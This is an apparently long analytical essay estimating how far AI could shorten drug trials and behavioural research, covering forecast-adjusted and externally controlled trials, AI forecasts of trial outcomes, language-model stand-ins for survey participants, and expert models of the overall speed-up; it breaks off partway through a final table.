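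Swissinfo reports that Unlearn's forecasts for Alzheimer's trials could make control groups about 35% smaller. If the treatment group stays the same size, the trial needs only 17.5% fewer people in total, and a correlation of about 0.46 between forecast and actual outcomes is enough for that. Much of the gain may be available without AI. If ordinary statistical adjustment already gives a correlation of 0.4, raising it to 0.5 reduces the number of participants by only another 11%.

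Enrolling 25% fewer participants would shorten recruitment in the average Phase 3 trial by about 127 days and leave follow-up time unchanged. If Phase 2 also enrolled 25% fewer, the baseline programme would be about four and a half months shorter, or 1.04 times as fast.

The method helps much less when the outcome is a rare event. Suppose half of participants have a 2% risk of a heart attack during the trial and the rest have none. Even a model that estimated everyone's risk exactly couldn't predict which of the people at risk would have a heart attack, so its forecasts would have a correlation of only 0.1 with the outcome and would reduce the number of participants needed by 1%. The model would be far more useful for recruitment, because researchers could enroll only people at risk and observe the same number of heart attacks in half as many participants.

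### Control groups from past data

A bolder approach is to drop some or all of the control group and compare treated patients with records of earlier patients, or with a model trained on those records. The substitute is sometimes called a synthetic or external control group. Using one can cut the size of a trial by half or more and let everyone who joins get the new treatment.

Platform trials that reuse earlier controls have to allow for changes in care over time. Controls from outside the trial may also have been sicker at the start, or their doctors may have measured the disease differently. In 1982 Henry Sacks and colleagues compared 50 randomised trials of six treatments with 56 trials of the same treatments that used past patients as controls. The treatment appeared to work in 79% of the trials with past controls and 20% of the randomised ones, mainly because the past patients had done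 worse than the randomised controls.

More data can't solve this problem, because a larger database reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a drug does nothing, but today's patients do better than past ones by 0.1 standard deviations because of better care. Researchers who compare 392 treated patients with a huge database of past patients will have about a 50% chance of concluding that the drug works, instead of the intended 2.5%.

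Breast cancer patients suffered from a mistake of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s. Women who had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant seemed to live much longer than earlier patients on standard treatment, but doctors had selected women who were fit enough for the procedure. Tens of thousands of women had it before randomised trials found that it did little or nothing to extend their lives.

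Records of past untreated patients can be an adequate control group when a disease follows a predictable course and the drug has a very large effect. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa for a form of Batten disease, a rare inherited condition in which children steadily lose the ability to walk and talk. The main evidence was a comparison of 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records. Few people would have wanted to give these children a placebo.

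The FDA's 2023 draft guidance on external controls warns that they are unlikely to give convincing evidence in many situations. The European Medicines Agency has signalled that it is open to simulated patients in trials for rare diseases, according to Swissinfo. If AI produces drugs with effects as large as Amodei expects, more of them could be tested against past or simulated patients, because a bias of 0.1 standard deviations hardly matters when the effect is 2 standard deviations. For drugs with ordinary effects, it is safer to keep a small randomised control group and add data from past patients only if the two groups have similar results.

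### Forecasting whole trials

Some companies now simulate both groups. SURPASS, the American programme for adaptive trials, wants teams to plan their trials this way. Other researchers use language models to simulate participants in surveys and psychology experiments. In medicine, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters story from October, reports that the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT shared forecasts of several important trials with Reuters in July, before the results were known. Five of the first six forecasts were correct.

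| Treatment | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a type of muscular dystrophy | Too little benefit | Failed |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Succeeded |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease (first trial) | Failure | Failed |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Succeeded |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Failed |

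Sharing the forecasts in advance makes them much more credible than a model's score on old trials. But six trials is a small sample. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five right 11% of the time, and a forecaster who is right two-thirds of the time would do so about 35% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the company's accuracy runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

Four of the six trials failed or had weak results, so someone who always predicted disappointment would have got four right. Another simple comparison is to always predict success in Phase 3, which should be right about two-thirds of the time because about 66% of drugs pass. Researchers would need about 80 forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AI that is right 80% of the time from that rule.

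A correct forecast is more impressive when it contradicts what experts and investors expect. Novartis's shares fell 11% when del-desiran failed. If success would have raised them by 2%, investors put the chance of success at about 11/(11 + 2), or 85%, so BioinvestGPT did well to predict failure. But like most experts, it wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would succeed. Vohnoutka (2026), in *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks*, reports that heart doctors widely expected the drug to work, and Fidler (2026), in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class*, calls the result a surprise.

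BioinvestGPT has also predicted that two Phase 3 trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab will fail, along with Phase 2 trials of zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The results are due by the end of 2026. Correct predictions about zasocitinib would be only modest evidence of the model's skill, because nearly two-thirds of drugs fail Phase 2. Takeda's research chief told Beasley that he doesn't think AI is close to making definitive predictions. Biogen's head of clinical development for immunology objected that only two biological drugs have won approval for lupus, so an AI that learns from the past may be biased toward predicting failure.

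### Larger tests of trial forecasts

Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes a study by Perlman and colleagues, who simulated 22 past heart trials with 24 comparisons between treatments. When their model predicted success, it was right 79% of the time, and it identified 89% of the successes. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.83. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the comparisons succeeded. If 70% did, always predicting success would have given an F1 score of 0.82.

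The same team simulated VESALIUS-CV, a large trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab. They predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78, and the trial found 0.75. They say they fixed the model before the results came out, but they published the forecast afterwards. The result was also fairly easy to predict, because an earlier trial of evolocumab with more than 27,000 patients had found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for a similar outcome.

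Much larger studies have found that trial results are partly predictable. In 2019 Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong trained a model on several thousand combinations of drugs and diseases. Given one drug that won approval after Phase 3 and one that didn't, the model ranked the approved drug higher 81% of the time. Some of its most useful inputs were the results of earlier trials and how quickly those trials had recruited participants, which nobody could know before testing the drug on people.

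Insilico Medicine, the developer of rentosertib, has published some of its forecasts of trial outcomes in advance. Its researchers reported in 2023 that 79% of their Phase 2 forecasts had been correct so far. Always predicting failure would be right about 64% of the time in an average set of Phase 2 trials, so the forecasting model may well have some skill, but too few trials had finished to say how much.

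A moderately good forecast could still help a company choose which drugs to test. Suppose a model accepts 89% of the drugs that would pass Phase 2 and rejects half of those that would fail. The success rate of the drugs the company tests would rise from 36% to 50%, so it would run 2 trials for each success instead of 2.8.

This would also mean rejecting about one in nine drugs that would have worked. If companies never tested the drugs the model rejected, nobody would find out which rejections were mistakes, and the data used to improve the model would never include them. Companies could limit this problem by occasionally testing a rejected drug, ideally one with a new mechanism.

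Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, the trial-planning company, argues that by 2027 to 2029 it will probably no longer be ethical to enrol patients in a trial that, according to simulation, will most likely fail. He agrees that human trials will always be necessary. His argument is somewhat persuasive when the treatment is painful and patients have good alternatives, but the forecasts published so far are too unreliable to justify stopping a trial for a disease with no good alternatives.

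### Toxicity and dose

Simulation already replaces some experiments on how the body handles a drug. Companies model how quickly people absorb the drug and clear it from the blood, then use the model to choose doses. In 2020 the FDA approved giving the cancer drug pembrolizumab every six weeks instead of every three, based mainly on such a model. In a trial of about 100 patients with melanoma, drug levels in the blood were close to what the model predicted.

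This worked because researchers had measured pembrolizumab in thousands of people and knew which levels were effective. They have no such data for a new drug, so they still have to start with low doses and increase them. But better predictions could reduce the number of participants needed in Phase 2. Comparing one well-chosen dose with placebo takes two groups, instead of the five needed to compare four doses with placebo.

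Toxicity is harder to predict, though computers already predict some kinds well. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated how 62 drugs affect human heart cells and correctly classified 89% of the drugs by whether they cause dangerous heart rhythms, compared with up to 75% for tests on rabbits. The drugs' risks were already known, and the heart's electrical activity is one of the few parts of human biology that scientists can describe with good equations. Liver damage can depend on rare immune reactions that are much harder to model.

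Animal tests are not a very high standard to beat. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues looked at 150 drugs and found that animal studies had predicted 71% of the harms later seen in people. If AI did better, it could remove months of animal work and prevent some failures in Phase 1, but most of the baseline programme comes after Phase 1.

### Data that nobody has collected

A more basic objection to all these methods, raised in Transformer's article, is that AI can't learn from measurements nobody has made. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that optimists often cite, learned to predict protein shapes from a large public collection of structures that biologists had spent about 50 years measuring. No comparable collection exists for cancer. Researchers usually have to destroy a cell to measure what is inside it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment and can't show how the same cells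 would have changed.

A much more capable AI could get more out of existing data by combining old trials, hospital records and laboratory results. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, doubts that anyone can clean up much of this data. He may be too pessimistic, because AI is now good at sorting messy records. But sorting can't recover a patient's protein levels from 2009 if nobody recorded them.

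One reply is that researchers can collect the missing data on a very large scale. UK Biobank has followed about 500,000 British volunteers for more than 15 years and holds their genetic data, scans and medical records. In 2025 Artem Shmatko and colleagues trained a model on data from about 400,000 of them to forecast more than 1,000 diseases, then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark. Models like this could help researchers find people at high risk and improve the forecasts they use to adjust trials.

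These datasets mostly show what happens to people under ordinary care, so they can't directly show what a new drug would do. Genetics is a partial substitute, because some people are born with a gene variant that acts a little like a drug, and drugs with such genetic support succeed more often. Pelacarsen had this support but failed. BioinvestGPT's co-founder told Beasley that its model had "got the mechanism wrong" because it left out inherited differences in the size of the particle. The company found the mistake only after more than 8,000 people had taken part in the real trial.

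The more direct reply is Teslo's proposal to run many more small, early trials. These are too small to show whether a drug prevents deaths or causes a rare harm, so models would learn about those effects more slowly. But if researchers ran 100 two-year trials at the same time, each testing a drug for a different new target in 60 people, a model would have 100 new examples of how people respond by the end of the two years. The trials would need 6,000 participants altogether, fewer than Novartis enrolled to test pelacarsen.

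## Language models as stand-ins for participants in behavioural research

Experiments on behaviour are often much shorter than drug trials. Researchers can test whether a message changes people's minds about a tax by showing it to half of an online group and asking everyone the same questions ten minutes later. They can finish recruiting within days. Many studies in psychology, economics and persuasion work this way.

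Faster thinking therefore helps more here than in medicine. Suppose a project takes 26 weeks of planning, analysis and writing, plus two weeks of data collection. If AI made the desk work ten times faster, the project would take 4.6 weeks instead of 28. Replacing the participants with simulations would save at most two more weeks, but also money. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. If simulations were reliable, researchers could test thousands of ideas for the same price. A team that needs each result before planning the next experiment would also avoid a two-week wait between experiments.

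### How a simulated participant works

In the simplest method, researchers describe a person to a language model by traits such as age, sex, education and politics. They show the model what a participant would see and ask how that person would answer. They repeat this for many profiles, with and without the message being tested, and the difference between the two average answers is the predicted effect.

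Nobody can observe how a real person who saw the message would have answered without it, but a simulation can produce both answers. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the effect on simulated person i as

τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the person's characteristics and g is the model's answer with the treatment (1) or without it (0). This removes chance differences between the two groups, but it doesn't help if the model misjudges how people react. Simulating more people won't fix that either.

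Researchers can also give the model much more information about each person, train it on real participants' answers, or ask it to forecast the effect directly, without simulating individual participants.

Researchers mainly score the results either by comparing each simulated answer with the answer of the person it imitates or by comparing predicted effects with the effects in real experiments. They often report a correlation, which measures whether the predictions are in the right order and proportion but not whether they are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the actual shift.

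### Forecasting the results of experiments

In the best-known test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The team published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026. The economist Steve Bickley reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

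An exaggerated prediction of an effect's size can leave the experiment that follows with too few participants. Researchers who expect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and want an 80% chance of detecting it will enrol 98 people per group. If the true effect is 0.2, they will have only about a 29% chance of detecting it.

Other tests of GPT-4 also gave good but uneven results. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that its forecasts for a large study of emotions and gender correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. It also cites a test on 276 field experiments in economics, in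 which a model picked the right outcome about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that such predictions were less accurate for studies of gender and for countries outside the West.

Newer models can also forecast the size of an effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that researchers had registered for 36 economics studies and compared their forecasts with 1,459 results. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from the 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Half of its forecasts were within about 0.05 standard deviations of the result. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing zero.

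Some of that error comes from the experiments, because chance affects their results too. Where Vivalt could subtract this part, the average squared error was 0.0145. An experiment with n people per group has an average squared error of about 2/n in the same units, so the forecasts were roughly as accurate as an experiment with 138 people per group. This is impressive for forecasts that cost almost nothing, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 392 people per group. Accuracy also varied a lot between papers, and a few badly forecast ones account for much of the error.

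The exaggeration seems to be much smaller than with GPT-4. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 higher on average. The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. However, Vivalt could use only results that closely matched a question in the original plan, and studies with detailed plans may be easier to forecast.

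### Models trained on experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from what they have done so far, usually more accurately than models that psychologists built specifically for the task.

Simulating a participant from start to finish is harder, because there are no real choices to guide the model. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a task in which the better of two options changes without warning. In some runs, Centaur never adapted. Llama, the general model on which Centaur is based, predicted people's choices less well but came closer to the expected switch when it played by itself. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur kept following old rules for too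 long, and a simple model designed for the test predicted people's choices better.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur has learned only one task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less when Centaur is used as a stand-in for participants, because a stand-in only has to continue the story correctly.

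Language models predict people's answers better after training on more varied experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Training on some of the experiments brought their best model's predictions for the others 36% closer to the real spread of answers.

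### Copies of particular people

A more ambitious approach is to build a digital twin, a simulation of one real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for roughly two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers the researchers had held back.

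| Measure | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's survey answer | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Spread of survey answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Average error in economic games, on a 0–1 scale | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (two weeks later) |

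People don't always give the same answer when asked a question again, so an accuracy of 72.8% is closer to the practical limit than it looks. But always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so a demographic profile added almost nothing.

The richer simulations still exaggerated the effects of the experiments almost fivefold. This is partly because simulated people vary too little, and researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.70 of its real size, the effect looks 1.4 times its real size. Most of the eightfold exaggeration in the demographic simulations must therefore have another cause, unless answers varied much less in the experiments than in the survey.

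Interviews about participants' life stories didn't help with the economic games, where participants could win real money. Simulated players still chose the most profitable option too often.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the twins and the same people 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

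The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes and life stories, while Peng and colleagues asked about things like sharing a particular article or applying for a particular job. Peng and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4.1, an older model, but found no overall improvement with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

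### Weak groups and changing answers

Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that synthetic surveys estimated American public opinion poorly. Errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The simulations also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

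These biases vary. Bickley reports that in the GPT-4 study of survey experiments, predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Researchers therefore can't measure a model's bias once and apply the same correction to every study.

Simulated answers can also change with the wording of the prompt, the settings and the version of the model. Asking a model to forecast the effect may give more stable results than asking it to play each participant. When Vivalt repeated the same requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97. Changing the prompt made little difference to the forecasts' accuracy.

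But a stable answer can still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey about plant-based meat that Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran in three weekly waves, with real people and with 21 simulated samples from three families of models. The simulated samples could reproduce one another closely without matching the real people as closely.

### Checking for memory

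A language model may reproduce an experiment's result only because the published paper was in its training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stick with an option already selected for them. The digital twins showed a strong default effect in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one.

The usual safeguard is to test models on results that were unpublished when their training data ended. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, the correlation for unpublished experiments was 0.90, slightly higher than for the full set. Vivalt used only papers released after each model's cut-off, gave the models no internet access, and searched for earlier talks or summaries that might have revealed the results. Vivalt also told the models to report any result they recognised. They reported none in the final set, but did report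 some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded.

Vivalt also removed the papers each model forecast best, up to half of the total, in case the model had seen them. The forecasts for the remaining papers still beat the simple average. Memory therefore can't explain most of the models' success, although they may do better on experiments that resemble published ones.

### Correcting simulations with real people

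Researchers can use a small real sample to measure a simulation's error and subtract it. Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated people say they would share an article. Of 500 real people, 45% say they would share it, but simulations of those 500 people gave 61%. The simulation is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole population is 44%. In an experiment, researchers make this correction separately for people who got the treatment and people who didn't.

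*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of statistical correction with attempts to make simulations realistic enough to use by themselves. The correction is safer because it stays valid even with a bad model, although the study then needs more human participants than it would with a good one.

Simulated answers can reduce the number of real people an experiment needs, by the same formula as adjusting a drug trial for a forecast. With unlimited simulations and the best weighting, the number falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20, at which an experiment that needed 784 people would still need about 753. Park and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.64 for survey questions with ordered answers, which could cut the number by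 around 40%. But their simulations required a two-hour interview with each person, which is longer than many experiments.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, compare several versions of the correction and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between real answers and simulated ones.

Researchers could reduce the number of participants further by treating a forecast of the effect as if it were an earlier experiment. If Vivalt's forecasts are as informative as data from about 276 people, a new study could get the precision of 784 people with 508. This works only if the model is as accurate on the new question as it was on the old ones. If it isn't, the combined result will be biased, and the researchers may not notice.

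### Choosing experiments and replacing them

Simulations are much more useful for deciding which experiments to run than for replacing them. Suppose researchers have ten messages and can test only one. With perfect knowledge, they would choose a message about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. With forecasts that have a correlation of 0.85 with the truth, they would choose one about 1.3 standard deviations better. Similar messages may be harder to rank than different experiments, but even a correlation of 0.4 would give them a message about 0.6 standard deviations better than average. They would choose the same message if every forecast were doubled.

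Vivalt suggests running experiments where the forecasts are most uncertain and the result could change a decision. This is sensible, provided researchers also test whether some of the confident forecasts are still right.

Using simulations as the final evidence is much riskier. In one of the experiments that Park and colleagues used, real people showed no clear effect, but simulations based on demographics showed a significant positive effect and those based on survey answers a significant negative one. Without the real participants, nobody could have known which result to believe. After trying to reproduce a survey of 996 Americans, researchers at Prolific recommended simulations only for exploratory work, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, though Prolific makes its money by supplying real participants.

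### Behavioural questions that take years

Some behavioural experiments involve waits that can't be shortened and are as long as those in drug trials. Even in research on persuasion, a ten-minute study can't show whether people keep their new opinions. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months, which they could learn only by waiting that long.

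The effects of schooling can take decades to appear. In the Perry Preschool experiment, which began in Michigan in 1962, researchers randomly assigned 123 poor children to a preschool programme or a control group. The programme raised the children's IQ scores, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. By age 40, however, 36% of the programme group had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55% of the control group. Researchers who relied on IQ at age ten would have concluded that the programme had largely failed.

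Better early measurements can sometimes shorten the wait. In 2019 Susan Athey and colleagues showed that employment records from the first 18 months of a Californian job-training programme could predict its effect over nine years. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, they could check the prediction only because the nine years had already passed. AI could search for such measurements in many old studies at once, but few experiments have followed people for decades.

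The effects of years of technology use are even harder to study. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, which made the participants slightly happier. An experiment on the effects of ten years of social media would take ten years, and many people in the control group would probably start using it anyway. The apps would also change during the study, so the results might describe products that no longer exist. Researchers who want to know how growing up with AI companions affects adult relationships have the same problem, and they also have no data from an earlier generation to train a model on.

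## Models and expert estimates of the total speed-up

Most studies of AI in research measure how it performs on a single task, such as reading medical records or predicting the result of a survey. Only a few people have estimated how much faster AI could make research as a whole, and their answers range from about 1.1 to 10 times.

### Amodei's tenfold forecast

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He imagines this AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that does nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments through robots or human assistants.

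He thinks a few discoveries, roughly one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Many are general tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. If AI raised the rate to ten a year, discoveries of this kind that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years would take 5 to 10.

Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess but gives reasons for it. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

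The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because in the 1980s CRISPR was one of many unexplained features of bacterial DNA, and nobody could have known how much it would matter. Scientists who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money.

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, since experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives examples of the delays. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its experiments. Some of these delays are avoidable. For example, researchers could replace *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with a species that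 divides every 9.4 minutes.

McCarty leaves out clinical trials, but Amodei's forecast has to include them if progress means treatments that patients can get. Amodei allows about a year per drug and "a few tries" to get it right. He notes that COVID-19 vaccines took nine months and thinks they arguably should have taken about two. Two months seems too short, even counted from the first injection in a person. Moderna's participants needed six weeks to get both injections and build immunity, which would have left less than three weeks to count cases.

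The forecast depends heavily on each try taking one year. Three such tries fit into five years, but at the current median of 8.3 years from first human test to approval, a team has time for only one try in a decade.

### The Vienna model

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Eight of the speed-ups were for thinking tasks and 12 were for laboratory work.

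Five of the speed-up figures for thinking tasks are 3 or less, including 1.7 for professional writing and 2.2 for programming. The other three are above 100. In one of those, an AI wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors say they need 10 to 40 hours. The figures for laboratory work range from 1.5 to 100.

The team used these to build two scenarios. In the first, current AI makes both laboratory work and thinking twice as fast. In the second, future AI makes laboratory work 25 times as fast and thinking 100 times as fast. They applied both scenarios to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months cannot be shortened because cells and animals take time to grow. The table gives the project's length in months.

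| | Laboratory at today's speed | Laboratory 2 times as fast | Laboratory 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the fastest case, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The fixed 3 months then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%, so even infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.6 months. If AI sped up thinking a hundredfold but didn't speed up laboratory work, the project would take about a year.

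Some of the evidence for the high figures is weak. A robot chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, and a person would need about 344 days to do the same. But the robot handled 16 samples at a time, so much of the gain was in throughput, and no single experiment finished 40 times sooner. Three of the 12 laboratory figures come from one protein-engineering project. The first, one to two times as fast as usual, describes the actual project. The other two, 3 to 6 times and 15 to 50 times, are its researchers' estimates of what better conditions would allow. The 90-fold figure comes from a company that sells remote laboratory services, and the 100-fold figure comes from a doctoral student's anecdote.

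### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took an average of 72 months, including 20 months of experiments and 14 months to get the work published.

The researchers judged whether the 25-fold and 100-fold figures were plausible for their own projects. All seven who answered thought 100-fold was too high for designing experiments. Seven of eight thought the figures were too high for generating hypotheses and for running experiments. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork, and six of eight rated 100-fold as plausible or too low for writing papers.

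The survey covered only eight people, and because it supplied the figures, it doesn't show what speed-up the researchers would have predicted themselves. But if AI made everything except the experiments 100 times as fast, and the experiments took as long as before, the researchers' average project would shrink from 72 months to about 20, a 3.5-fold speed-up.

Even that estimate may be too high, because the model counts time spent on publishing as thinking time. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although other research suggests that a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Most of the review period therefore appears to be waiting, which faster thinking would do little to shorten.

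The researchers disagreed most about biological and physical time limits, which three called crucial and two called minor or insignificant. Differences between their projects probably explain some of this. One researcher who called the limits crucial had to take blood from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after treatment. A third researcher described a team that spent 12 months optimising the wrong thing, a delay that better judgement could have prevented without making any experiment faster.

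### A realistic fixed time

A drug programme has far more than three fixed months, though three may be reasonable for work on cells. In the average Phase 3 trial, treatment and follow-up after the last enrolment take 462 of the 1,476 days from final plan to finished report, or 31%. If the same share of all human testing is fixed, the baseline programme has about 22 fixed months out of 117. If recruitment can't go any faster either, 66% of human testing is fixed, or 46 months.

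| Project | Total, months | Fixed, months | Speed-up if the rest is 2 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory project | 36 | 3 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Drug programme, follow-up fixed | 117 | 22 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Drug programme, follow-up and recruitment fixed | 117 | 46 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The fixed time makes little difference to the speed-up from current AI. For future AI, it reduces the speed-up from 8–10 times to 2.4–4.6 times. Making the rest of the research 100 times as fast, instead of 25, would raise the upper figure only from 4.6 to 5.1.

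These figures assume that trial designs stay as they are today. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately excluded the possibility that AI could replace experiments with simulations or make some of them unnecessary. Surrogate endpoints and stronger drugs could also shorten the fixed time.

### Forecasts from companies, doctors and forecasters

Companies that run trials have more modest goals. GSK aims to speed up all its trials by 15%, and a Novartis spokesperson said the time saved with AI can add up to months over a programme, according to Aaj News' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*. If human testing took 15% less time, the baseline programme would be 1.10 times as fast.

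OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites an estimate that AI tools could cut human testing time by more than 20%. A 20% cut would make the whole programme 1.13 times as fast. The figure is far below Amodei's, which is striking because OpenAI sells AI to drug companies.

Eser and colleagues cite a much bolder forecast that AI in drug discovery and safety assessment could halve development times within three to five years. Halving the baseline would remove 58 months. Discovery and animal testing take only 31 months, so even eliminating them would leave 27 months to cut from human trials and review. They also cite a consultancy's estimate, which seems more realistic, that companies could cut the last step before human testing from about 24 months to 12 to 15.

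Surveys show roughly what professionals expect, but rarely ask about calendar time. In a poll reported in Sermo's *How AI is reshaping drug development in 2026* (2026), 29% of doctors expected AI to speed up drug development significantly in the next 5 to 10 years, 37% expected moderate improvement and 3% expected no meaningful change. The poll didn't define "significantly".

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most expert forecasts of AI progress fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. It asked experts what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered. The top quarter of experts forecast 50% and the bottom quarter 10% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). AI could discover every new drug without shortening any trial, so this isn't a forecast of speed. At today's pace, a drug approved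 in 2040 would have to enter human testing around 2032.

Adoption will also take time. Officials at Medable told Axios that AI agents could become a standard part of some trials in three to five years. In a poll at a London conference, half of trial experts named trust and regulatory uncertainty as the main obstacles to AI (Beaney 2026, *Clinical trial experts cite trust and regulatory uncertainty as AI barriers*).

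### An estimate for three kinds of treatment

An average does not show the large differences between treatments. The table below gives estimates of how long it would take to develop a vaccine against a common acute infection, a drug for advanced cancer and a treatment that slows ageing. "Strong AI" means AI that does the thinking and paperwork almost instantly, runs laboratories well and designs a candidate that works the first time. "Reformed rules" means regulators let phases overlap, review data as it arrives and accept surrogate endpoints.

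All figures are in months. M marks a measured input, I an input inferred from measurements or published estimates, and A an assumption.

| | Vaccine, present rules | Vaccine, reformed rules | Cancer drug, present rules | Cancer drug, reformed rules | Ageing, present rules | Ageing, reformed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human testing | 12 I | 2 M | 12 I | 6 I | 12 I | 6 I |
| Early trials | 12 A | 4 M | 20 A | 20 A | 20 A | 20 A |
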